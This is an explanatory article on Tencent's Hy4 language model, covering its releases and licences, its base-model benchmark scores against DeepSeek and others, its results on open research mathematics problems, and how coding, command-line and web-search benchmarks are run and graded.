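# Tencent's Hy4: benchmark results against open and closed frontier models

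## The Hy4 release and the models it was compared with

Hy4 is a large language model from Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging app WeChat. It reads text, images and video, and can operate a computer by typing commands or by looking at the screen and clicking. Tencent's Hunyuan team develops it for outside developers and for the company's own products, including WorkBuddy, an assistant for office work, and CodeBuddy, an assistant for programmers.

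Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November 2026, saying that a "significant leap in performance and capabilities" now "ranks it among the world's leading open-source AI models". Some coverage, such as Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026), is dated 5 November.

The claim is more cautious than it sounds, because "among" does not specify a rank and the comparison leaves out every model that the public cannot download. Tencent used similar wording in August, when it put an early version, the Hy4 preview, in "the top tier of open-source models", although the model has changed more since then than the wording. Dotson (2026), in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model*, reported that Tencent had substantially scaled up both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of data, and post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. But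 rivals had new models too, so the preview's place near the top in August does not show that Hy4 was near the top in November.

Tencent calls Hy4 "open-source", though "open-weight" is more exact. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, under whatever licence the maker sets, but the training data and training code may not be included. Tencent had not yet released Hy4's weights on 4 November. It promised them "in the coming days" and published them sixteen days later.

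According to *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西), Tencent also acknowledged in its launch blog that a fairly large gap remains between Hy4 and the best closed models, which people can use only through the maker's products or programming interface. Tencent said the gap appears mainly on its own difficult test sets in frontier mathematics, long software projects, model development and questions about images. This admission deserves more weight than most statements in a launch post because a company has little to gain from inventing it.

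Tencent's admission about its internal tests was worded more strongly than 智东西's description of the public results, which noted only "a certain gap" to two US models. The public tests may be easy enough that strong models all score near the top, or developers may have trained on similar material. The difference in wording is too little evidence to tell which. In either case, a small gap on a public benchmark is weak evidence of a small gap in ability.

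Tencent found that Hy4 clearly trails frontier models at designing open-ended biology experiments. It also says it kept offensive cybersecurity material, such as exploitation and penetration techniques, out of the training data, so a low score on a hacking benchmark would partly reflect that choice.

### Versions and dates

Tencent put out several models under the Hy4 name in twelve weeks, and their scores are easy to mix up.

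| Date (2026) | Release |
|---|---|
| 28 August | Hy4 preview, a text-only early version, with its weights |
| 4 November | Hy4, the final model, through Tencent's products and programming interface |
| 16 November | Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper model, also as a service first |
| 18 November | Weights of Hy4 flash |
| 20 November | Weights of Hy4, with a system card |

TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026) gives the smaller model's launch date, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) gives the date its weights were released. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026) reported that the main model's weights followed on the 20th, together with the system card, which describes the developer's safety tests, their results and the known risks.

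That last release included three versions of Hy4. The standard model follows instructions. A compressed copy uses FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits to save memory. The base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or act as an agent. Developers test base models differently, usually by placing a few solved examples before each question, and a base model's score is a poor predictor of how the finished model would do on the same questions.

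Hy4 flash is a separate model, not a faster setting of Hy4. It has about 224 billion parameters, uses 12 billion of them at a time, and takes text and images. Tencent recommends it for everyday office work and the larger Hy4 for complex jobs such as long software projects, according to *Tencent Hy4-flashシリーズ公開* (2026) by Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows downloadable models.

Hy4's language part has 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, the same as the preview. Hy4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a fragment of a word). In the preview, eight of 256 experts plus one shared expert process each token, so only about 6% of all parameters are used at a time.

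This design keeps the computation per token closer to that of a much smaller conventional model, as the consultancy IntuitionLabs explains in a review of the preview. It does not reduce the memory the model needs. In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, Willison (2026) gives the total size of the preview's files as 1.56 terabytes. The full model is therefore far too large to run on an ordinary computer, and most people who test a model of this size use remote servers.

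Both the preview and Hy4 have a context window of about one million tokens, which is how much material the model can take into account at once. This matters most for long tasks with many tool calls. When 智东西 had Hy4 build a 3D model of Tencent's penguin mascot over several rounds of corrections, the session used about half the window. A model with a window less than half as long would have had to drop or summarise its earlier steps.

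The final version adds vision to the preview, which accepted only text. The preview therefore has no scores on image tests, and Tencent's statements about progress since August can apply only to abilities that both versions have.

### The rivals

Tencent published a table of benchmark results with the launch. According to 智东西's summary, Hy4 beats models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on several public benchmarks of agentic coding, search and office work, but remains some way behind models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. (In an agentic task, the model works over many steps with tools such as a command line, a browser or files.) The summary names these three models only as examples, so Tencent's table may include others.

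Tencent reported that Hy4 was the best open-source model in a blind test with finance professionals. It gave scores for three rivals, which implies that it counts them as open too. Tencent ran a similar test of the preview on engineering tasks. A separate table covers the base model, and Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026) reproduces part of it. A test with WorkBuddy users compared Hy4 flash with a small US model.

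| Model | Maker | Status | Where Tencent compared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | open | Hy4 launch table; Hy4 finance test |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | closed | Hy4 launch table |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | Hy4 launch table |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open | Hy4 finance test |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open | Hy4 finance test; preview engineering test |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open | Preview engineering test |
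| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, DeepSeek-V4-flash-Base | DeepSeek | open | Base-model table |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | Hy4 flash user test |

Tencent compared Hy4 with recent models. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the finance test, Tencent used a build named DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, whose suffix appears to be a date, 17 October.

The DeepSeek entry, V4.1-Flash, belongs to the company's smaller "Flash" line. The larger V4 Pro was still on sale in November, since 智东西 compares Hy4's price with it. Beating V4.1-Flash therefore does not necessarily mean beating DeepSeek's best model, although a newer small model can outperform an older large one. The table above includes the Pro line only as a base model.

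Alibaba's flagship Qwen model, Qwen4-Max, cannot have been in the launch table, because TechNode lists its launch among the news of 16 November. An earlier Qwen model could have been there, but 智东西 names none in its examples.

US labs also have stronger models than Sol and Opus, the two that the outlet named. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on research group Epoch AI's capabilities index until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, five days after Tencent's announcement, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also came out after the announcement. So by the time Hy4's weights were available, it was probably further behind the strongest closed models than it was behind Sol and Opus.

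### How a benchmark score arises

To score a model, a tester chooses the tasks, the software the model works in, how long it may reason, how many attempts it gets, and how to grade the results. Each of these choices can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between two rival models.

The fewer questions a benchmark has, the less a small lead means. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 90% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 86% to 94%. Some of the random variation cancels out when two models answer the same questions, but a one-point lead on a test of that size is still hard to distinguish from no lead. Public tasks have another weakness because their questions and answers may end up in a model's training data.

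A model's harness is the software around it that supplies its tools, instructions, and limits on time or steps. The harness hardly matters for a multiple-choice question, but in a programming job of several hours it determines whether the model can search the web, what information it receives when a command fails, and when it has to stop. The same model can therefore get quite different results in two harnesses.

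Tencent trains Hy4 together with its own products. According to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026), product teams helped train the model and evaluate it against real workflows. A test inside Tencent's WorkBuddy therefore favors Hy4. The result is a fair measure for WorkBuddy's users but a poorer guide for someone who plans to run the model in other software.

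Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More effort usually helps on hard tasks, but it always takes more time and tokens. Willison found only two values in the preview's configuration, "high" and "no_think", while other developers offer finer steps. If a table compares one model at its highest setting with another at a middle setting, the difference in scores reflects the settings as well as the models. Tencent acknowledged on the preview's model card that the model tended to reason for longer than necessary and check its own work too often, which an accuracy score alone doesn't show.

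The number of attempts and the way they are counted affect a benchmark score because a model does not give the same answer every time. Tencent recommends running the preview at a temperature of 0.9, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output. A model that solves a certain task half the time has an expected score of 50% on a single attempt. If the tester allows four attempts and counts the best, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If all four attempts must succeed, it falls to about 6%. Readers therefore need to know the rule for attempts to interpret a score.

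A person or a program then has to grade the output. A script can compare a number with the right answer or run a program against a set of tests. Slide decks and investment memos have no answer key, so testers use human raters or another language model as the judge. Human raters can grade without knowing which model produced which output, but they disagree with one another. A model judge is cheaper and more consistent, but it may be biased towards a certain style.

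A developer that reports on its own model makes all of these choices and also chooses which benchmarks to publish. Even in good faith, it may know which instructions suit its model best and put less effort into finding the ones that suit a rival. The problem is worse when outsiders cannot repeat the test. Dotson points out that Tencent gave percentage gains over the preview on two game-development benchmarks but did not release the underlying scores. Without them, a gain of 20 percent could mean a rise from 10 points to 12 or from 70 to 84.

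Outside evaluators apply one procedure to every model, which makes their rankings easier to trust, though not neutral in every respect. Arena, which rates models from real user sessions, and Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, each measure something different from Tencent's tables. A model may also score worse in a general-purpose harness if its developer tuned it for another one. The tested copy may differ from the developer's as well. For the preview, Tencent's instructions for the two main serving programs load the compressed FP8 version, so a hosting company that follows them offers that version instead of the full one. The effect on scores may be small, but it can contribute to different results between two honestly run tests.

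### The licences

Until 20 November, outsiders could test Hy4 only on servers that Tencent or its partners controlled. With the weights, anyone with enough hardware can in principle repeat a test on a fixed copy of the model, if the licence allows it.

Tencent released the Hy4 preview under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification and does not restrict who may run the software or publish results from it.

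Reports conflict on the final model's licence. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) again gives Apache 2.0. Local Model Watch, which automatically collects such details from Tencent's official repository, lists the base version of Hy4 under "tencent-hy-license", Tencent's own licence. The repository label is the better evidence, and it fits with Hy4 flash, whose weights Tencent had published two days earlier under what TechNode calls the Tencent Hy License. TechNode may have carried Apache 2.0 over from the preview. Alternatively, Tencent may have put the standard and base models under different terms, though that would be odd for a single release.

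A company licence can contain restrictions that Apache 2.0 does not, and Tencent has used one before. After the release of Hy3, the previous generation, the Hugging Face user ilintar wrote a post titled *Thank you for the model and the license change!*, which thanked the company on behalf of "a person in the EU" for listening to feedback and removing a term that concerned the EU. Users in Europe therefore have reason to read the new licence before downloading.

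The licence terms also appear to affect testing. Local Model Watch runs some of the models it covers and publishes its own measurements. Its articles on Hy4 and Hy4 flash both have a heading for measurements it has not carried out for licence reasons. It is unclear from the heading which clause prevented the tests, and a small site may just be cautious. But if larger testers read the licence the same way, independent evidence on Hy4 will keep coming mainly from evaluators who use the hosted service, where Tencent or a hosting company decides which copy of the model responds.

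## Knowledge, reasoning and mathematics

Tencent published a long table of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics scores for Hy4's base model, but for the finished Hy4 it left out some of the best-known tests. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) describes a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 21 November, where users noted that the Hunyuan team had given no result on GPQA Diamond, a small set of graduate-level science questions. The team replied that benchmarks of that age had saturated, with strong models now all scoring near the maximum, and that it preferred newer, harder ones.

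That is a fair reason not to rank the top models by GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions. But readers still can't check whether Hy4 has reached the level where the test stops being useful. Tencent did report the base model's score on MMLU, which is even older.

### How to test a base model

A base model has learned only to continue text, so when given just an exam question, it may well write a second question instead of an answer. Testers therefore put solved examples before the question, all in the same layout, so that the most natural continuation is an answer in that layout. In a "5-shot" run of a multiple-choice test, the prompt contains five questions with their correct letters and then a sixth that stops at "Answer:", and the tester checks which letter the model produces. A zero-shot run has no examples, so the result depends more on how the tester words the request.

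A dagger in some rows of Tencent's table marks macro-averaged accuracy, according to Local Model Watch, which copied the scores from Tencent's model cards. This usually means computing the accuracy for each subject and then taking the unweighted mean. If a test has *K* subjects, and the model answers *c*ₖ of the *n*ₖ questions in subject *k* correctly, the macro average is (1/*K*) Σ *c*ₖ/*n*ₖ, while ordinary accuracy is Σ*c*ₖ / Σ*n*ₖ. For example, a model that gets 90 of 100 law questions and 540 of 900 physics questions right has an ordinary accuracy of 63% but a macro average of 75%, because the macro average gives both subjects equal weight. Two developers can therefore report different scores for identical answers if they use different averages.

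### The base-model scores

Every model in the table below is a base model, and all scores are Tencent's own measurements, in percent.

| Benchmark | Examples | Hy4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-flash | Hy4 flash | Hy3 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU† | 5 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| MMLU-Pro† | 5 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 65.8 |
| MMLU-Redux† | 5 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 87.6 | 87.0 |
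| SuperGPQA† | 5 | 62.7 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 57.8 | 52.3 |
| C-Eval† | 5 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 90.1 |
| CMMLU† | 5 | 93.1 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| SimpleQA | 5 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 31.3 | 37.5 | 26.4 |
| Chinese-SimpleQA† | 5 | 83.9 | 76.6 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 69.6 |
| AGIEval, English† | 3 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 76.3 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| AGIEval, Chinese† | 3 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| HellaSwag (3,000 items) | 10 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
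| PIQA | 4 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Social IQa | 0 | 82.7 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| KOR-Bench | 3 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| C³ | 0 | 82.4 | 78.3 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 75.9 |
| U-MATH | 5 | 71.6 | 64.8 | 57.4 | 69.8 | 60.9 |
| OCW Courses | 5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| MBPP-plus | 3 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 77.4 |
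| BigCodeBench (Full) | 0 | 47.9 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| Belebele (5 languages)† | 5 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

Hy4 scores above DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 17 of these 21 tests. On six of the 17, though, the lead is half a point or less.

MMLU, one of the six tests, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, from school chemistry to professional law. A law question might describe a contract dispute and offer four possible rulings. All five models score between 87.5% and 91.6%, so Hy4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro differ by at most 4.1 points. Some questions have wrong or disputed answer keys, which puts the practical maximum below 100%. On MMLU-Redux, a version that researchers rechecked for such errors, Hy4 leads by 0.4 points. On ARC-Challenge, which uses school science questions, DeepSeek's smaller model slightly outscores its larger one, so the test is probably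 weak evidence of Hy4's ability too.

A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the near tie with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hy4 also leads by only half a point on MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions with up to ten options and where the best score in the table is 73.9%. The two base models seem about equally good in mainstream academic subjects.

Hy4 pulls ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on more obscure material. SuperGPQA has over 26,000 questions from 285 graduate fields, many of them narrow, and usually offers about ten answer options. A question might give the operating conditions of an industrial process and ask for the yield. Hy4 scores 62.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 54.8%, and with that many questions the gap is far too large to be luck. Tencent may have trained on more specialist text or on more text that resembles the test, but it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

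SimpleQA asks short factual questions with a single correct answer, such as the year a little-known scientist won a prize, and gives no options to choose from. Hy4 scores 57.2%, against 52.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 26.4% for Tencent's own Hy3 preview. Size probably explains much of the gain over Hy3 preview, because larger models tend to retain more rare facts, and Hy4 flash, with less than a third of Hy4's parameters, scores 37.5%. On the Chinese counterpart, Hy4 scores 83.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 76.6%. On Belebele, a multilingual reading-comprehension test, all five models score about 94% or 95%. INCLUDE tests local knowledge in many languages with questions from exams in many countries, and Hy4's base model scores 88.1% on it, against 82.8% for Hy4 flash.

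Hy4's largest lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.6 points on Social IQa, is also the least reliable. The test describes an everyday situation, such as someone spilling a drink on a friend, and asks how the friend will probably feel. All three Tencent models score above 80% and both DeepSeek models score around 73%, whatever their size or generation. It would be odd for Tencent's older, smaller model to be better at social reasoning than DeepSeek's biggest. It seems more likely that Tencent's prompt suits its own models, or that its training data contains similar exercises.

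KOR-Bench is a better test of reasoning because its questions include the rules needed to answer them, so memorised facts help little. For example, a model might have to evaluate an expression that uses a newly defined arithmetic operator. Hy4's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrinks to 2.2 points on this benchmark.

Hy4's results on the two mathematics tests are mixed. It leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 71.6% to 64.8% on U-MATH, which contains roughly 1,100 university problems with free-form answers, such as finding the volume of a solid of revolution. It trails DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 66.7% to 68.2% on OCW Courses, which takes problems such as solving a differential equation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's online course materials. The original OCW set has only 272 problems, so a deficit of 1.5 points is about four problems. The standard error of each OCW score is nearly 3 points, which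 makes the U-MATH result stronger evidence.

Hy4 does worst on code. In MBPP-plus, the model writes short Python functions from descriptions, such as a function that returns the elements two lists share, and a script runs each function against many test cases. Hy4 scores 74.0%, below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 79.1% and the Hy3 preview's 77.4%. The benchmark has just under 400 tasks, so the gap between Hy4 and its predecessor could be partly chance.

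Chance cannot explain Hy4's low score on BigCodeBench, where the tasks require functions from real software libraries, for instance to read a data file and plot its contents. Hy4 scores 47.9%, while the other four models score between 57.5% and 59.6%. Hy4 flash scores 11 points higher than Hy4 here but lower on every other test in the table, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a real difference in programming ability. The run is zero-shot, so perhaps Hy4 often continued the text in a form that the grading script could not execute. A typing error is also possible, since 57.9% would be in line with the other scores. Whatever the cause, this result is poor evidence about the coding ability of the finished model.

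Local Model Watch's copy of the table includes no base models from the Kimi, Qwen or GLM families. Tencent's own comparison may be wider, because the site says it omitted some columns from its copy of the Hy4 flash table. For the previous generation, Tencent compared its base model with ones from Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The leading US models could not appear in any such table because their makers do not release the base versions. The scores therefore support the claim that Hy4's base model matches or exceeds DeepSeek's in knowledge, but they do not show how it ranks among open models.

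### From the base model to the finished one

Post-training can change how base models rank. Much of current models' reasoning skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. How much a model gains depends on the problems its developer chose, the reliability of the scoring and the computing power used. The few-shot format also leaves out most of what this training adds. A base model mostly imitates the length and style of the examples in its prompt, whereas the preview uses deep reasoning by default, according to Tencent's model card *Hy4 Preview*. The card recommends that mode for complex tasks such as mathematics.

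A lead in stored facts should survive post-training better than a lead in mathematics, because a model that calculates carelessly can learn to check its steps. If a model never learned the year of an obscure prize, it cannot work out the answer by thinking longer, though it may be able to search the web.

There are some signs that Hy4's advantage shrank after pre-training. Its base model is 26 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-flash-Base on SimpleQA and 10 points ahead on SuperGPQA. 雷峰网's *姚顺雨带队近一年，腾讯混元追上来了吗？* (2026) reports that the finished Hy4 scores 35 on Artificial Analysis's general index and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 33. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. The comparison with the base models is loose because the index also covers coding and office work, and V4.1 Flash is a later version that may have a better base. Still, the Hunyuan team told Reddit users that Hy4 has significant room for improvement,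 especially in post-training, and that the team is investing heavily in reinforcement learning.

The preview showed a similar imbalance in August. In *Hy4，很好，很腾讯*, the commentator 翔哥 (2026) noted that the preview improved on Hy3 much less on the mathematics benchmark HorizonMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, than on agentic tests. 翔哥 attributed this to Tencent's focus on office work and software engineering in post-training. Tencent has since expanded post-training, so the imbalance may be smaller in the finished Hy4.

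Tencent's experts judged Hy4's grasp of basic biology to be good, 智东西 reported, so its weakness at designing biology experiments is not mainly due to a lack of knowledge. Tencent ranks Hy4 first among open-source models on TenureTrail, an internal test of 123 research tasks, including mathematical constructions and physical modelling, in seven disciplines. This result is more favourable, but the test is Tencent's own and the ranking leaves out closed models.

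### Research mathematics

On 4 December Tencent published results for the finished Hy4 on 140 previously unsolved mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 59.3% of them (83 problems) in a single attempt and Hy4 solved 26.4% (37 problems), 凤凰网科技 reported. The standard error of Hy4's score is 3.7 points, so the 33-point gap is not due to chance in which problems Tencent picked.

Tencent also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4. The outlet's written summary gives pass rates only for GPT-6.1 Sol and Hy4, so Hy4 may not have come second.

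Hy4 also cost more, averaging $4.81 per problem against $1.55 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Dividing each cost by the pass rate gives about $18 per solved problem for Hy4 and about $2.60 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Long reasoning is a likely cause. According to Yicai Global, the Hunyuan team acknowledged on Reddit that Hy4's overly long chains of thought are a known issue, and called "overthinking" the hardest behaviour to fix in post-training.

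Of the solutions Hy4 presented as complete, 9.5% were wrong, compared with 14.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Open problems have no answer key, so the scores depend on whoever checks the proofs. Tencent released Hy4's full reasoning for 52 problems that it solved. The single-attempt rate implies only 37, so the 52 probably include every problem that Hy4 solved at least once in several tries. Outsiders can check these solutions but cannot tell from them how strictly Tencent graded the other models. If Tencent's choices favoured Hy4, the true gap to GPT-6.1 Sol would be wider than the published one. The result is consistent with the company's admission at launch that Hy4 lags in frontier mathematics.

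One of the 52 is a negative answer to a 65-year-old question in geometric tomography, the study of how to reconstruct a shape from partial measurements. A directed X-ray of a convex body (one without dents or holes) from a point *p* gives, for each direction, the length of the part of the body that lies on the ray from *p* in that direction. Hammer's problem is to find how many such X-rays are enough to determine the body. Hy4 constructed two different convex bodies that have identical directed X-rays from two points, so two X-rays do not always suffice.

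Hy4 produced the complete construction in one of eight attempts and reported in the other seven that it had not solved the problem. HyProver, a system of cooperating AI agents that Tencent released at the same time, then extended the result to general dimensions and to a broader class of measurements. Hy4 can thus produce new mathematics despite its low pass rate, at least when someone runs it repeatedly and checks the output.

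Tencent's is the only test of research mathematics that includes Hy4, but an independent one from October included another open-weight model. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each for ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a harness built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none.

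The reviewers considered the Kimi system generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it about ten months behind. First Proof concluded that open models lag much further in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks. Kimi K3 is older than the Kimi K3.1 Pro in Tencent's test, and ten problems is a small sample. Still, Hy4's result is similar, with fewer solutions at a higher price.

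The best closed models have little room left to improve on some mathematics benchmarks. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (henry, 2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions. Tencent did not list GPT-6 Astra among the models it ran on the 140 open problems, so Hy4 may be further behind the best closed models than the 33-point gap to GPT-6.1 Sol suggests.

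## Coding, search and tool use

Tencent makes its broadest claims for Hy4 in agentic work. Its launch table covers public tests of programming, web search and office tasks, and is the main basis for ranking the finished model above other open ones. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports that Hy4 beat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on several of these tests. *实测腾讯Hy4*, from a second outlet, 爱范儿 (2026), adds GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro to the models it beat. Both outlets printed the table only as an image and gave no scores in their text, so their summaries give the order of the models but not the margins.

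The claim that Hy4 leads DeepSeek on "several" tests is plausible but modest. Hy4 may trail on others, and it is only two points ahead of V4.1 Flash on Artificial Analysis's general index.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, scores 11 points higher than Hy4 on the same index, which makes the win over Kimi the least secure part of the claim. Both results can be right if Hy4 wins on some of the tests Tencent chose and loses on most others. The index also covers science and general knowledge, so it doesn't refute a lead in coding or search. Z.ai had a newer model than GLM-5.3, GLM-5.4, by early December.

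Hy4's ranking below GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is easier to trust because it fits Tencent's admission of a large gap on its own long software projects. 爱范儿 calls Hy4 the strongest open-source model, which goes further than Tencent did, since a model can come first on several benchmarks and place in the middle on the rest.

### From a repository to passing tests

SWE-bench Pro, one of the benchmarks listed on the preview's Hugging Face page, draws its tasks from changes that programmers have already made to real software projects. It was built by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. Its public part has 731 tasks.

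Suppose a user reports that a library for reading tables from text files loses the last row when the file does not end with a line break. The tester restores the project's code repository to its state just before a human fixed the bug, and puts it in a container, a sealed environment with all the software the project needs. The model receives a description of the problem and a command line, but does not see the tests that will decide its score.

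A capable model might first search for the code that splits a file into rows. It then writes a small file with three rows and no final line break, runs the library on it and gets only two rows, which reproduces the bug. The cause is a loop that stores a row only when it reaches a line break. The model adds a line of code to store any text left at the end, runs the library again and gets three rows.

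When the model runs the project's existing tests, one fails because files that end with a line break now produce an extra, empty row. The model adds a condition to skip empty remainders, and the tests pass.

The harness then applies the patch, which is the difference between the old and new code, to a clean copy of the project and runs two groups of tests. The first group contains tests that failed before the human fix and must now pass, and the second contains tests that passed before it and must still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes. If it had stopped after its first repair, it would have scored zero even though it had fixed the reported bug.

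This grading method is objective, but it can be unfair when the hidden tests require something the description omits, such as a particular function name. SWE-bench Pro reduces this problem by adding written requirements and details of the expected interface. SWE-bench Multilingual, also listed on the preview's page, applies the same basic procedure to 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, is another software-engineering benchmark. Tencent measured a score of 64.6 on DeepSWE v1.1 for Hy4 flash, the smaller model, according to 吴 (2026) in *腾讯混元开源 Hy4 flash GGUF 量化权重及配套推理代码*. This score does not carry over to Hy4.

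The number also cannot show whether flash improved on the preview, because the preview's Hugging Face page gives no version number for DeepSWE, though it gives one for SkillsBench, another of its benchmarks. A new version of a benchmark may replace tasks, repair faulty tests or change the time limit, and any of these can move a score by several points even if the model stays the same.

Tencent also ran the test on a compressed copy of Hy4 flash, meant for people who want to run the model on their own machines. Its files take up about 145 gibibytes instead of 410. The copy scored 64.3, and its results on all four tests Tencent ran were within 0.4 points of the original's. That difference is well within the noise of most coding benchmarks, since a score near 64% on a 500-task test would have a standard error of about two points. The compression therefore does little harm on these tasks, though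 it could still lower scores by as much as a point.

### Work at the command line

Terminal-Bench is broader than SWE-bench Pro because its tasks go beyond fixing code. The model gets a written instruction and a command line inside a container. It might have to compile an old program from source, recover data from a damaged database or train a small text classifier to a required accuracy. When the model stops or runs out of time, a script checks the final state of the container, regardless of how the model reached it or described its work. For the database task, the script might check whether a certain file exists and contains the right records.

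Version 2.0 of the benchmark has 89 tasks. A score of 85% has a standard error of 3.8 points, so a lead of two or three points between strong models is weak evidence that one is better. Developers often average several runs, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

The Hy4 family's weakest result came from a harder variant, Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which the preview solved 15 of 77 tasks (19.5%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 29%). The user zli12321 posted the result on Tencent's Hugging Face discussion page for the preview.

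Longer tasks are harder partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete 61% of 50-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the decline is usually less steep. Two models with nearly equal scores on short tasks can still have very different scores on long ones. A score of 19.5% is therefore compatible with good results on ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks, and it may be respectable if rivals also do badly.

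The result is also for the August preview, and Tencent says it improved performance on long tasks in particular for the final version. 智东西's own trials gave some support for this, as Hy4 kept to the original goal through many rounds of revision better than earlier Hy models had. The outlet also thought Hy4's reasoning looked more concise than the preview's, and Hy4 made small changes to a web page in only a minute or two. These are impressions from a few sessions, and rerunning the 77 tasks on the final model would give much better evidence.

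Other users added results for nine more benchmarks to the preview's page, including SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Toolathlon-Verified. Most of these posts label the numbers "community evaluation results", but users can submit scores that someone else measured. One early post covers five benchmarks. Running that many agentic and coding tests on a 770-billion-parameter model takes a lot of computing time, so the user may well have copied Tencent's figures. Such results should count as independent evidence only if the person who posted them ran the tests.

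### Searching the web and using tools

Many questions in search benchmarks are too easy for a model with a large memory. OpenAI designed BrowseComp, a widely used test with 1,266 questions, so that the answers are hard to find but easy to check. A question in this style might ask for a novel whose author taught at a school that burned down in the 1930s and whose translator later became a diplomat. No single search will find the novel, but anyone who has the title can quickly confirm each clue.

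The model receives the question, a search tool and usually a tool for opening web pages. It might begin with a list of school fires, look for teachers who became novelists, and drop each candidate whose translator does not fit. It then submits a short answer, which another model compares with the reference answer, giving no credit for partial progress.

A long search can fill the context window with useless pages. Some harnesses then delete or summarise older material so that the model can continue, while others end the attempt. Several developers of open models report scores both with and without this step, because the difference can be large. Hy4's window of about a million tokens should make the step less necessary than it is for a model with a short window.

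智东西 tested search in an ordinary office task, asking Hy4 for a slide deck on SpaceX's third-quarter results from documents on the company's investor site. One file downloaded very slowly, so Hy4 took the same text from the US securities regulator's website. Another was blocked in its region, so Hy4 searched for the missing information elsewhere and noted the restriction in its answer. The reporters checked several figures in the slides and found them correct. Disclosing that a source was unavailable is important in a financial presentation, but BrowseComp does not score it.

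For tools other than search, many benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Scale AI's MCP-Atlas offers 220 tools on 36 servers, and most of its tasks need three to six tool calls. The tasks do not name the tools, so the model must work out which ones it needs. For example, it might have to find a company's address in a database, look up the local weather with another tool and combine the two in its reply.

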